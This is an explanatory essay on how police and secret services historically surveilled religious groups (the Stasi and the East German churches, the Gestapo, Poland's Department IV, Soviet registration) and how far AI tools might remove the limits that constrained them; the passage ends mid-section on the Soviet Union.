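# Historical surveillance of religious groups and the risk of AI-enabled repression

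## How states watch religious groups, and what limits them

State surveillance of religious groups is the collection and use of information about believers, clergy and congregations by police, intelligence services and other officials. Democracies and dictatorships both do it. For most of the twentieth century, officers sat through services, members of the congregation reported in secret, and clerks typed up and filed what came in. There were rarely enough people to do this work. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now transcribe a sermon, translate it, pick out the names and match the faces at the door, at far lower cost than a clerk could. Whether that lets a state watch a whole faith depends on what limited it before. Software can make up for a shortage of clerks, but it is less clear that it can make an informant honest or tell one dangerous worshipper from ten thousand harmless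 ones.

### Why governments single out religion

A nervous government can see a congregation as a rival even if the group is small and nobody in it cares about politics. The congregation already has the hall, regular meetings, money and trusted leader that a new opposition movement would need. Its members are loyal to an authority the state did not appoint, they talk to each other in a place the state does not run, and their leaders or funds may come from abroad. *The Impulse to Orthodoxy* (Levy, 2018) describes how post-Soviet governments have recast "non-traditional" religion as a threat to national sovereignty since the late 1990s. Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan have restricted Jehovah's Witnesses, Ahmadi Muslims and Falun Gong on those grounds.

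Politics seems to matter at least as much as doctrine. Sarkissian (2015), in *The Varieties of Religious Repression in Nondemocratic Regimes*, compared 101 countries without competitive elections between 1990 and 2010. She argues that governments with almost no political competition and deep religious divisions restrict every group, including friendly ones, so that none grows strong enough to destabilise them. In her account, governments facing somewhat more competition restrict only some groups, and those facing still more, in societies that religion does not divide, mostly leave believers alone. Muslim-majority countries range from the repressive end of her scale (Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan) to the free end (Albania and Senegal). She grants that real cases are messier than the theory. She studies restriction in general, so applying her account to surveillance is an inference, but a small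 one, because a government that fears a group enough to restrict it has the same reason to watch it.

Fear of violence differs from the other motives because it sometimes has a basis in fact. The strongest official case for watching a religious setting is that some plots have formed in one. According to *Staff Statement 16*, from the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, Mohamed Atta and Ramzi Binalshibh first met at a mosque in Hamburg in 1995. Atta became one of the pilots and Binalshibh a key coordinator. In Spain, 46.1% of the people police arrested for jihadist activity between 1995 and 2012 had radicalised in mosques or other places of worship, according to ICERMediation's *Mosques’ Vital Role in Preventing Radicalization*, which cites research by Fernando Reinares and colleagues. A police chief who knew this and chose not to watch such places would have to justify that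 decision after an attack.

But 46.1% is the share of suspects who had radicalised in a place of worship. Before it watches a mosque, a police force needs to know the share of worshippers who become plotters, which the Spanish figure does not give. The pattern has also shifted. Combating Terrorism Center's *Differential Association Explaining Jihadi Radicalization in Spain* reports that, among detainees arrested in Spain between 2013 and 2016 whose history the researchers could establish, 35.3% radicalised only online, 24.4% only offline and 40.3% through both. "Offline" covers any physical setting, including private flats as well as mosques.

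Plotters also know where the police look. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the 2001 attacks, told interrogators that he had ordered his conspirators to keep away from mosques. He made an exception for two hijackers in California, whom he told to pose as newly arrived students and ask for help at local mosques. This account comes from a detainee, and the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms* rejects another statement he made in the same interrogations. If he was truthful, an officer following those two men would have had good reason to follow them into a mosque, but general surveillance of mosques would have missed most of the other conspirators.

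### Suspicion, belief and repression

An investigation based on individual suspicion begins with information about conduct, while surveillance based on belief begins with membership in a faith. The Handschu Agreement, a court settlement that bound the New York City Police Department, set a legal standard of the first kind. As quoted by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), it let police investigate political activity only on specific information that a person or group was committing a crime, was about to commit one or had threatened to. The *NYPD surveillance complaint* describes the second kind. In it, Muslim New Yorkers accused the same department of working since 2002 on the premise that Muslim belief and practice are themselves grounds for scrutiny, though a complaint presents only one side's case. A rough test is whether the police would have opened the file if the same person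 had done the same things but belonged to another faith.

In practice, suspicion of individuals can be hard to separate from surveillance based on belief. The Handschu wording allows suspicion of a "group", and a congregation is a group. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI supports authoritarian rule, warns that badly defined thresholds of suspicion can be stretched to cover entire religious minorities. The distinction matters a good deal for AI. A police force that requires individual suspicion has fewer people to watch and can often manage with its existing staff. Watching people for their belief means watching everyone who shares it, and the cost of labour has been a barrier to that, sometimes the only one.

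Surveillance is also distinct from repression. Sarkissian defines repression as the nonviolent suppression of civil and political rights related to religion, such as banning a group or stopping it from meeting or owning property. Everyday usage also includes detention and violence. A state can repress a church without watching it closely, for example by refusing to register it, or watch one for years without acting on what it learns. The two overlap in the chilling effect, where people give up lawful worship, speech or association because they believe they may be watched, whether or not they are.

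### The stages of the work

Police manuals describe the surveillance of religious groups as a set of routine tasks. According to a study of China's domestic security police in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, an authoritative policing textbook lists their tasks as collecting and analysing intelligence, detecting and acting against people who endanger stability, targeting religious and ethnic groups, and recruiting informants. The list includes religious groups as targets in their own right, without mentioning any crime. The work has six stages, including steps that such lists leave implicit.

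| Stage | What officials do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying members | Work out who belongs, from registers, attendance, dress, names or contacts | Staffing |
| Collecting information | Follow, film, listen, intercept, copy documents | Staffing |
| Infiltrating | Recruit informants in the community or send in undercover officers | Source |
| Analysing | Read, translate and connect the material, and build a dossier on each person or congregation | Analysis |
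| Predicting | Decide who is likely to do something the state fears | Prediction |
| Acting | Question, warn, arrest, detain, close the building | Enforcement |

In practice, security services skip stages or run several at once. An informant, for example, both collects information and identifies people. Listing the stages in order is still useful because an AI system that speeds up one stage may not help with the next.

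The AI systems that matter most here either identify people or read. Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match among stored pictures. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) notes that American police have arrested the wrong people based on these matches, and that the software has been less accurate for people who are Black, East Asian, American Indian or female. A large language model is trained on text and can read, translate, summarise and write. Many can now also process sound and images. These models usually run on their makers' computers, where the maker can refuse a request or close an account. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers produced by training) are public, and run it on their own machines without the maker's supervision.

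### Five limits

The *staffing limit* is the shortage of people to watch, listen, transcribe and translate. It constrains even China's surveillance system, the largest in the world. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei, a political scientist who used local government yearbooks to work out how the system operates, says that local authorities may assign five people to watch one key target around sensitive dates. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would need about 8.5 million secret police, but its entire uniformed force is about 2 million. To make up for the shortage, the Communist Party uses universities, neighbourhood committees, state firms and informants. Pei roughly estimates that there are 9.8 to 15.4 million informants, mostly unpaid. Even so, he estimates that the two main watch lists cover slightly under 1% of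 the population, and thinks adding another 1% could overwhelm the system.

Pei concludes that Chinese surveillance depends more on labour and organisation than on cameras. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that China's new law on ethnic unity, which reaches into classrooms and homes, is so broad that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce it. Both views can be right, since the tasks differ. Much of the labour Pei describes is physical, such as checking in person that someone is where he should be, and a language model can't do that. It can replace transcribers and translators, and camera software can replace some of the people who watch screens.

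Infiltration depends on informants who are well placed and truthful, and the difficulty of finding them is the *source limit*. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, put great effort into recruiting inside the churches for this reason. Money and equipment do not solve the problem. Pei thinks governments that buy Chinese hardware will not get China's results, because they lack the party's reach into daily life and so cannot recruit informants on its scale. Better software does not correct false reports either. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that local officials underreport trouble when their superiors want calm and exaggerate it when their superiors want vigilance, and that an automated system can make these distorted reports look like hard data. A state might instead weaken the source limit by taking what people say directly from their phones,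 which would reduce its need for informants without making them more reliable.

The *analysis limit* is the gap between what a state collects and what anyone can read, connect and use. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could have sorted through them. AI could transcribe and interpret them, and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties. Amodei is describing a possibility, but parts of it already exist. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI system questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. Of the five limits, the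 analysis limit looks the most exposed, because language models are designed to read large amounts of material quickly.

The *prediction limit* is the difficulty of telling in advance which few people will do something rare. It comes from the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being searched for. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a 99% accurate system searching a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it correctly classifies 99% of the dangerous people and 99% of the harmless ones, it catches nearly all ten threats. It also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless people, which is about 10,000 false positives. Roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

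Anastasopoulos and Lian say no amount of processing power can change this. That is a little too strong, because a system that wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000 would produce about ten false positives, and the police could check them all in an afternoon. It is less clear that any signal separates future attackers from other people that well, especially once people learn what the police look for and stop doing it. Australia's domestic intelligence agency warned in June 2026 that terrorism threats are becoming harder to predict, according to SBS News' *ASIO boss reveals Australian resident's link to synagogue plot* (2026).

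A worse problem for religious groups is that the arithmetic of rare events protects people only when the state is looking for something rare and cares about being wrong. A government that wants a list of everyone who prays at a certain mosque is looking for something common and visible there, so this limit gives those worshippers almost no protection.

The last limit is the *enforcement limit*, the need for people willing and able to question, arrest and detain. Amodei thinks it does restrain present autocracies, because people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Tokson gives the example of South Korea in December 2024, when the president sent troops to take over the National Assembly and they did not fire on the unarmed staff and politicians blocking their way. He adds that human employees can also leak what they see, which a machine will not do of its own accord. But the limit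 is unreliable, because a regime may still find enough people willing to use violence. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that when millions of Iranians protested in January 2026, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. AI affects this limit less directly than the others, because a language model can draw up an arrest list, but a person or an armed machine still has to make the arrests.

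### What each kind of record leaves out

Almost everything known about these limits comes from people who had reasons to record some things and omit others. Secret police files describe methods and targets in detail, but officers wrote them for their superiors, and those who wanted promotion had little reason to report that their best informants were inventing information. Courts can force a police department to hand over documents and can question its officers under oath, but only when someone has learned enough to sue. Even then, secrecy rules may keep out the most sensitive material.

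Leakers release documents that officials never meant the public to see, sometimes whole databases. The material usually covers one office in one period, and comes without anyone to explain what its codes mean. Researchers who have no leak rely on fragmentary evidence. Pei used yearbooks in which local governments report their achievements, and he warns that procurement records show what equipment the police bought but very little about how they use it. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 study focused on Britain, had to infer from leaks, procurement requests and public statements that intelligence agencies probably use AI to map relationships and pick out targets.

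AI companies are a new source of evidence about state surveillance. They can see what users ask of models that run on the companies' computers, and some publish accounts of misuse they have caught. But they choose what to publish, have a product to sell, and cannot report misuse they failed to notice. Their records will also not include a police force that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

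## The Stasi's files on the East German churches

In early December 1989, East German protesters occupied the Stasi's regional offices while officers were still destroying records. A 1991 law opened the surviving files to researchers and to the people named in them. The officers had never expected a pastor to read these files, which record what they learned about the churches and what they complained they could not learn.

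The Protestant churches drew most of this attention. In 1949, 82% of the population belonged to them, according to Todaro (2022), in *L’infiltrazione dei collaboratori non-ufficiali del ministero per la sicurezza dello stato*, and the ruling party, the SED, did not run them. At first the state used force. It jailed at least 140 pastors between 1950 and 1960, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi archive. From the 1960s the SED relied more on a strict reading of the rules for public events. In the 1970s and 1980s the Stasi also tried harder to place informants in the churches' governing bodies, according to Schultze (1996), in *Stasi-Überwachung der Evangelischen Kirche der Kirchenprovinz Sachsen*, a report to the synod, or elected assembly, of the Church Province of Saxony, a Protestant church based in Magdeburg.

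### How Department XX/4 worked

The Stasi's church department, XX/4, was one of nine parts of Main Department XX, which also dealt with culture and the political underground. It had sections for Protestants, Catholics and "sects", and worked through branches in the fifteen regional offices. Colonel Joachim Wiegand ran it from 1979 until the end of the Stasi. Much of Todaro's account of his methods comes from Wiegand himself, who gave interviews for a 2019 book and had some reason to make his department's work sound clever.

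In autumn 1989 the whole main department had 461 staff in Berlin, more than 200 of whom ran informants, and nearly 1,000 more in its regional branches, according to Stasi-Mediathek. The Berlin staff had just over 1,500 informants, or about seven per handler. Handlers in the regions could have more. Bürgerkomitee Dresden (1992), a citizens' committee that examined the Dresden office, found that a case officer usually had 15 to 30. The Berlin department had only 90 formal operations open against suspects, 59 of them checks on individuals.

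Recruiters often chose theology students or young pastors who were unhappy with their studies or their posts. Officers at first introduced themselves as Stasi, but most pastors told their bishop, so officers began to pose as ordinary government officials, for example from the state office for church affairs. Wiegand sorted his informants into people who believed in socialism, people who wanted adventure, people who wanted a career and people the Stasi had blackmailed. He said most informed for personal advantage.

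Schultze describes the same approach from the church's side. A parish needed official permission for building work, youth events and much else, so its pastor had to talk to local officials regularly. The officials would also bring up his private concerns, such as a school place for his children or a visit from relatives in the West, and hint at a favour. Stasi officers quietly joined these conversations and offered a quicker way through the bureaucracy. They could also apply pressure. When one synod member needed to travel for an urgent family matter, the Stasi offered permission in return for reports, and he gave up the trip instead.

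Once someone agreed to inform, the handler gave him a code name and met him regularly in a safe flat. The handler used praise and criticism to keep the informant loyal, asked for everything he had heard, however trivial, and passed the material to specialists in the department. AI could now do some of this work, such as writing up the meeting, but the handler presumably spent most of his time keeping the informant willing to talk.

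The churches found a simple defence against recruitment. From the 1950s they advised anyone the Stasi approached to reply that he would tell his superintendent or bishop about the conversation. The Stasi then usually lost interest, as its own files on abandoned recruitments show. The church college in Naumburg explained the rule to every new student and kept a record of having done so. Schultze knew of only one informant among the lecturers of its senior seminary, who had started as a student. But the Stasi got one of its full-time employees appointed as the college's head of administration.

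### How many informants there were

Stasi-Mediathek gives the usual figure for 1989, about 189,000 informants of all kinds, 173,000 of them in domestic work. The figure comes from the Stasi's own statistics, which counted files, and a file did not always represent a person. In 2013 the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk objected in particular to counting two categories. One covered people who lent the Stasi a flat, an address or a telephone. The other, "social collaborators for security", consisted largely of loyal officials who talked to the Stasi much as their jobs required.

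The BStU, which then kept the files, tested his objection in its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Its researchers pulled 872 files, nearly all on safe flats and houses, and could use 502 of them. In 49% of the usable files they found no civilian informant, often because a Stasi officer had rented the place under a cover story. Of the 257 real hosts, 71 had also supplied reports. The sample probably overstates the share of files with no civilian informant, because officers still had the active files in their offices in autumn 1989 and may have destroyed those on real people first.

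BStU concluded that the uncertainties were too small to justify dropping either category. It conceded that the statistics had a bigger flaw, because they counted as "active" many informants who did nothing while their files sat for long periods in officers' steel cabinets. Only about 3,900 informants belonged to the most valuable category, those with access to suspected enemies, according to Stasi-Mediathek. That is about 2% of the total.

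Estimates for the churches differ even more. One claim is that almost 10% of the Lutheran church's workforce informed. The best available check comes from the Church Province of Saxony, which asked the archive about its pastors, other church workers and synod members. By late 1995 it had answers for 2,078 people, of whom the Stasi had registered 56 (2.7%) as informants. A 10% rate would have meant about 208. A church committee then read the files, talked to the people concerned and cleared 39 of them, which left 17 (0.8%). Schultze says registration rates in the other East German Protestant churches were broadly similar.

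Schultze's figures have gaps, most of which make them too low. They leave out people who had retired, died or left church service before the checks, including some of the worst offenders. Difficult cases also took longest to process. A count of everyone who informed at any time in forty years would certainly be higher. Schultze was not neutral either. He was a senior official of this church, and a 1980 Stasi plan lists him among its opponents. He expected the share to rise, but thought it wrong to assume that very many cases remained undiscovered.

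The archive's own Stasi-Mediathek also says that the Stasi won over Christians in leading church posts only in individual cases. Together, this evidence makes 10% look much too high for the Protestant churches as a whole.

The Stasi spread its informants unevenly, though, which an average hides. Schultze names two of the 359 religious teachers in his church as seriously compromised. He counts at least eight people in its head office who worked for the Stasi at one time or another, including the bishop's driver. Having an informant in every village is of little use to a service that wants to know what a church will do next.

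### What a registered informant was worth

The committee cleared 39 of the 56 registered informants, which raises the question of what registration meant. Colleagues may have been lenient, but there were also innocent reasons to talk to the Stasi. Zwie-Gespräch (1991), a periodical on the Stasi's legacy, points out that the Stasi had its own investigation department, so a pastor seeking a prisoner's release sometimes had to deal with it directly. It adds that the line between doing this and informing was fluid. Clergy in Schultze's church who made such contacts normally told a colleague, and told the Stasi officer that they did not regard the conversation as secret.

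Historians still disagree about whether registered informants always knew they were informants. A signed pledge would settle the question in most cases, but many files do not contain one. The Stasi Records Agency (BStU) examined the files of all 144 "social collaborators" registered with the Stasi office in Nordhausen at the end of 1988. About a third had signed a pledge, and the Stasi had formally appointed another group, nearly 15% of the total. The remaining files record neither a pledge nor an appointment. Thirteen files contain no reports, but 43 of the 144 people had reported on their private circles as well as their work, which is hard to explain as official business. Nearly all of the 144 were members of the ruling party, the SED, so the findings may not apply to clergy.

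The sharpest dispute is about the Catholic Church. Each bishop named one person to talk to the Stasi, which registered these contact men as informants. Bernd Schäfer, a historian who worked on the church's own inquiry, argued that the Stasi officers who dealt with the church were content with modest results and applied the label "informant" loosely, even to men acting on their bishops' orders. Henke and Engelmann (1995), in *Aktenlage*, a volume on the files' value to historians, thought he underrated the officers' skill. A contact man might have his bishop's permission to talk and still say more than the bishop knew. They wrote that only a full comparison with the church's own records could settle the question, and that nobody had yet made one.

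According to Henke and Engelmann, the Stasi's leaders complained for decades of poor information from informants, recruitment without a clear purpose and too many SED members among the informants. From 1968 the rules allowed officers to recruit party members only in justified exceptions, yet more than half of all informants still belonged to the party at the end. An officer could meet a recruitment target fastest with people who already supported the state, but such people were rarely invited to a pastor's discussion group, so recruiting was often hardest where the Stasi most needed informants.

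Even well-placed informants could have their own purposes. Some senior churchmen, in Greifswald for example, kept up their contacts with the Stasi to get things for the church, and succeeded. Bargaining gave them a reason to be selective about what they told it. Outright invention is harder to document, because detecting it requires a second record of the same conversation. Informants who wanted to keep their travel permits and handlers who wanted to look productive both had reason to exaggerate the importance of what they reported.

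In Magdeburg the Stasi got round the problem by planting its own people. Detlev Hammer, a Stasi officer, joined the church's head office as a lawyer in 1974 and rose to its governing board, where a second planted employee joined him. The two supplied detailed reports on the church leadership. Schultze found nothing comparable from before Hammer was involved. Two people in senior positions were more useful to the Stasi than a large number of ordinary informants, but it took years to get them there.

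### From reports to dossiers

A single report might combine information from several informants, and the Stasi often left what informants reported unused to protect them. In one case, Department XX/4 used one of its own sources, one run from Suhl and one run from Frankfurt an der Oder to describe a paper that church offices were circulating in confidence. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the report went to a general, a colonel and two offices, with a note that nobody could use it officially because that might expose the sources.

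At the lowest level of the Stasi, very few people sorted the incoming information. According to *Gegen Kirche und Krankenhaus* (Flach and Dreke, 2013), the small district office in Luckenwalde had four staff to select, assess and rewrite everything its officers collected. The Stasi relied on card indexes to find information again. Until about 1980 these included edge-notched cards, on which a clipped hole stood for a trait. A clerk pushed a rod through the stack at that hole, and the cards of everyone with the trait dropped out. In the 1980s the Stasi also built up a central computer database of people, but the main bottleneck remained because somebody still had to read each report and decide what to enter.

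It is hard to say how much of the material went unread, because officers seldom recorded what they had ignored. The Stasi could produce an overview when headquarters insisted on one. At the end of 1988, Berlin ordered a systematic survey of the church-based groups, something the church itself had never done. The Halle office compiled lists of leaders, participants and duplicated leaflets for every district in its region.

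The four-day synod in Halle in November 1980 shows how much work it took the Stasi to watch a church closely. Two regional offices drew up a joint plan and gave it to a task force of five officers. The officers had nine informants and planted staff at the meeting, arranged for bugging and checks on foreign guests, and reported to Department XX/4 by telex every day. Yet the meeting was largely open to the public. State officials attended as regular guests, and the church gave them its printed papers. Only the committees met in private. Hammer and his colleague wrote long notes of the open debates, with speakers' names, which is work that software can now do. They also reported from the closed committees, where the Stasi needed someone in the room or a hidden microphone.

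The Stasi watched the church closely but misjudged it. The delegates had avoided provocation, partly because they feared a Soviet invasion of Poland. In its closing report, the Stasi acknowledged their restraint but dismissed it as a tactic. In 1981 officers in Magdeburg called this church the most reactionary in the country and the tool of a long-term Western plan, though they admitted in the same paper that they had found no proof of direct influence by Western intelligence services. One reader wrote in the margin that the officers should name their criteria. The officers also expected Provost Heino Falcke to become the next bishop and keep the church hostile for another 13 years. The post went to Christoph Demke, whom the Stasi first considered a realist and later found unpredictable.

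These are two separate problems when assessing the risk from AI. A language model would have greatly helped the four people in Luckenwalde. The officers in Magdeburg already had the evidence and drew the conclusion their doctrine required. Software that summarised the same reports for them might only have led them to that conclusion sooner.

### Why the Stasi did not stop the protests of 1989

By the late 1980s the Stasi knew its church work was falling short. Its planning papers do not support Todaro's claim that Wiegand's campaign was the most successful anti-Christian espionage operation of recent history. In a lecture written at the end of 1988, an officer claimed progress, as such papers always did, but admitted that the Stasi had not managed to build a secretly led counterforce inside the Church Province of Saxony. Schultze notes that years of attempts to divide its synod and leadership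 had failed, and that opposition had grown.

The Stasi's report of 1 June 1989, published in English by German History in Documents and Images as *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, is more precise. The Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups, almost all of them inside the Protestant churches or dependent on church rooms and equipment. It sorted them into categories, including 35 peace circles, 39 ecological groups and 10 human rights groups. The categories add up to 156, although the text puts their total at under 150. About 2,500 people took part, 600 of them in leading roles, with a "hard core" of about 60. The Stasi named Christoph Wonneberger, among others, a Leipzig pastor who had organised the Monday peace prayers there. It also admitted that efforts to reduce the number of groups had failed because a new one formed for every one that dissolved.

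Four months later, on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig after the peace prayers. Police, soldiers and party militia stood ready but did not shoot. Honecker, the party leader, lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

The Stasi had the organisers' names and could have arrested sixty people in a night, but it lacked permission. Stasi-Mediathek explains that breaking up the groups by open force counted as a political question, so the Stasi needed Honecker's consent, and he hesitated because he feared for East Germany's reputation in the West. In the 1950s, the same ruling party had far fewer informants but was quite willing to jail pastors.

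The Stasi did lack a good picture of everyone else. The marchers in Leipzig outnumbered the activists in the June count by 28 to one. The Stasi had left sympathisers out of its figures and described many of them as misled by activists. Then thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary in August, and many activists decided it was time to speak out. Even with a perfect dossier on each of the sixty, the Stasi could not have predicted that. Better analysis of the public mood might have helped, and an earlier warning would arguably have brought an earlier crackdown, but the leadership had not acted when the Stasi reported that its own methods were failing.

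By October, stopping the protests would have meant shooting at a crowd rather than arresting a few dozen people. Police still beat and detained demonstrators in Berlin and Dresden in those weeks. In Leipzig, though, no clear order to open fire came from Berlin, and the commanders on the spot held back. Nor could they count on Soviet tanks, as the party had in 1953. The regime therefore lacked the political will to act in the spring and the readiness to use force on a large scale in the autumn. Only the second is a limit on enforcement in the strict sense. AI would have done little about either, unless it had persuaded Honecker in the spring that arresting the sixty was worth the embarrassment.

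### What the files can prove

Stasi files are strong evidence of what the Stasi planned, whom it watched and what its officers believed. Henke and Engelmann rate them above other East German records on anything the regime found threatening, such as public mood, economic failures and dissent, because the Stasi needed accurate information to do its job. They trust the files least where officers interpret events that touched on party doctrine. Some interrogation records from the 1950s contain confessions so absurd that only physical and psychological terror can explain them.

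A person's registration as an informant proves only that an officer opened a file. Showing that the person knowingly informed requires reports, receipts or a pledge, and preferably the person's own account. A missing file does not clear anyone, since officers destroyed many in 1989. When the church asked the archive about its staff, the archive disclosed who was registered as an informant, but not whom the Stasi had kept files on as targets. Those files came to light only when the targets asked to see them. Bishop Werner Krusche had one, under the code name "Eminence". Schultze assumed that his own list of watched clergy had many gaps. Published counts of informants are therefore more complete than counts of the people they informed on.

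The files also cannot show how the fear of informants affected people who never met one. Economists have since tried to measure the effects on trust and income by other means. Church workers at the time assumed that any medium-sized group had at least one informant. Some Berlin peace groups had several. But if the 56 registrations in Schultze's church had been spread evenly, only about two in five groups of twenty church workers would have included a registered informant. Members of the other groups would have had no way of knowing that nobody was reporting on them.

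## Gestapo, Polish and Soviet files on religious communities

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million East Germans, an unusually high ratio, so its files may not be typical. The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had far fewer officers. Poland's security service faced a church that nearly the whole country belonged to, and the Soviet state could largely decide who became a bishop. Limits of surveillance that appear in all three cases probably don't depend on conditions specific to East Germany.

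### How the Gestapo managed with so few officers

In 1937 the Gestapo had fewer than 300 staff in the Düsseldorf region for about four million people, roughly one for every 14,000. Krefeld, a city of about 170,000 in the region, had about a dozen officers. They could not have attended every sermon, and often they did not need to, because other Germans brought them information. *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (Gellately, 1997) describes a run of studies from about 1990 arguing that citizens who volunteered information were crucial to everyday terror.

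Robert Gellately's counts are the best known. For *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), he examined 175 files from Würzburg on suspected friendships or sexual relations with Jews. Denunciations from the public started 57% of these cases, and the Gestapo's own observation started one case. In similar data from his later work on Germans who befriended Polish workers, reproduced by the University of Oregon, denunciation was again the largest source of cases in almost every place he studied, and direct observation by the Gestapo did not appear.

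In other samples, the public started a smaller share of cases. In the sociologist Reinhard Mann's sample of 825 Düsseldorf files, which covered many kinds of offence, the public started 26% of cases and the Gestapo's own officers and informants started 15%. Many of the others came from other police forces, party offices or interrogations, and 13% of the files did not record how the case began. Much of the difference between samples probably comes from the types of offence, because neighbours were far more likely than police to know about a love affair, while police could find leaflets themselves.

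Johnson's *Nazi Terror* draws on more than 1,100 Gestapo and special-court files from Cologne, Krefeld and Bergheim. It argues that Gellately's emphasis on denunciation hides how the Gestapo spent its time. Ordinary Germans denounced for telling a joke or listening to a foreign broadcast usually got off lightly. Officers took the initiative against Communists, Jehovah's Witnesses and troublesome clergy, using informants, house searches and brutal interrogations. Gellately and Johnson may both be right, but Johnson's point matters more for a religious minority. Germany had only about 25,000 Witnesses in 1933, so even a police force that was tiny relative to the whole population could be large relative to them.

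Witnesses were also easy to identify, because they refused the Hitler salute and preached to strangers. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Jehovah's Witnesses* describes how neighbours reported Franz, an apprentice house painter in Austria, to the police. His boss kept him out of jail by saying his work was needed. Franz's father opposed military service, and the Nazis executed him in December 1939.

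The Gestapo took longer to break up the Witnesses' organisation. In August and September 1936 it arrested their national leader and many others. On 12 December the Witnesses who were still free distributed more than 100,000 copies of a protest resolution across Germany in one evening. The Gestapo broke the network only after more waves of arrests in 1937, in which officers beat names out of prisoners. The group's cohesion made it hard to infiltrate, but torture reduced the need for informants. An estimated 1,000 German Witnesses died in camps and prisons.

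The regime was more careful with the large churches. In the summer of 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killing of disabled patients, and copies of his sermons spread across the country. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang him. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, advised waiting because he feared losing the support of Catholic Westphalia during the war. Galen kept his post, although the regime had all the information it needed about him. It did execute three priests and a Lutheran pastor from Lübeck who had, among other things, passed on the sermons.

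Fear also made up for the shortage of officers. Schupetta, in *Die Geheime Staatspolizei in Krefeld*, notes that the myth of a Gestapo that was everywhere helped the regime by frightening people out of objecting. After the war, the myth was just as useful to Germans who wanted an excuse for having gone along. They are therefore likely to remember the Gestapo watching them more closely than it did.

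### Department IV and the Polish clergy

Denunciation works best against a group whose neighbours dislike it. In communist Poland more than nine people in ten were Catholic, so a priest's neighbours were mostly his parishioners, and the security service had to recruit informants one at a time rather than rely on denunciations. In 1962 the Interior Ministry created Department IV to deal with the churches, with a branch in each province. Its officers opened a file on every man who entered a seminary and kept adding to it after he became a priest. They also kept a file on each parish.

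Handke's *Agentura Wydziału IV Służby Bezpieczeństwa KW MO w Poznaniu w latach 1977–1983* reconstructs the work of the Poznań branch from annual statistics compiled for its superiors. The branch distinguished registered informants, called "secret collaborators", from "operational contacts", who cooperated more loosely.

| End of year | Registered informants | Operational contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 144 | not given |
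| 1977 | 168 | 44 |
| 1978 | 201 | 53 |
| 1979 | 225 | 53 |
| 1980 | 243 | 55 |
| 1981 | 344 | 65 |
| 1982 | 407 | 189 |

The steep rise began after the founding of the Solidarity trade union in 1980 and continued under martial law, which the government imposed in December 1981. Transfers account for some of the increase, since at least 70 of the 101 informants the branch gained in 1981 came from other parts of the security service. In 1982 it reported recruiting 162 people, but its total grew by only 63, so about 100 must have dropped out. The number of operational contacts nearly tripled that year, a jump that Handke says the statistics alone cannot explain. Martial law may have frightened people into talking, or officers under pressure for results may have registered anyone who would speak to them.

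In 1979, 116 of the 225 informants were diocesan priests and another 26 were priests in religious orders. Handke suggests that officers found it hard to reach men in religious communities and stay in touch with them. Keeping parish priests as informants was not simple either, because bishops moved them between parishes, often across a provincial border, and another branch then had to take them over.

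Only 13 informants worked in the bishops' offices, though the province had two important offices, in Poznań and Gniezno. Until 1981 the archbishop of Gniezno was Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, the head of the Polish church, whom the government regarded as one of its most dangerous enemies. Handke concludes that the officers were not very effective. That may be too harsh, because he does not say how many people worked in the two offices, and in Magdeburg the Stasi learned a great deal from just two planted employees.

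Historians have often estimated that 10 to 15% of Polish clergy informed, but the evidence is poor and the church has an interest in a low figure. A history committee appointed by the bishops found the cases "comparatively few" and "fairly irrelevant", according to *Poland, "Comparatively few cases of collaborationist priests in the communist era"*, a report by the Catholic news agency SIR. Tadeusz Isakowicz-Zaleski, a priest who had supported Solidarity, found other priests among the informants in the files. He asked his superiors what to do, and after months of silence they suggested that he destroy the evidence, according to a film from Journeyman Pictures.

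Even 15% would not have given the state control of the church, which trained its own priests and sheltered Solidarity's members in its parishes after the government banned the union. From 1978 the church also had a Polish pope, whom the government could not remove.

Jerzy Popiełuszko, a Warsaw priest, drew thousands of people to monthly Masses for the country under martial law. The security service followed him and had informants near him. In December 1983 police searched his flat and found explosives that officers had planted there. He kept preaching, and on 19 October 1984 three Department IV officers kidnapped him on the road, beat him, tied him up and threw him into the Vistula. His driver had jumped from the car and raised the alarm, so the government could not hide the crime. Hundreds of thousands of people came to the funeral, and in February 1985 a court convicted the three officers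 and a superior.

Popiełuszko said what he thought in front of a full church, so the officers already knew his views. They killed him after watching, threatening and framing him had failed to silence him, and his death made him a martyr. Better analysis of his sermons would probably have changed little.

### Registration and recruitment in the Soviet Union

To worship legally in the Soviet Union, a group needed at least twenty founding members, who had to give their names to the authorities. From 1965 the Council for Religious Affairs, a government body with regional commissioners, decided which groups to register. It could also withdraw a priest's registration, which he needed to serve a parish legally.

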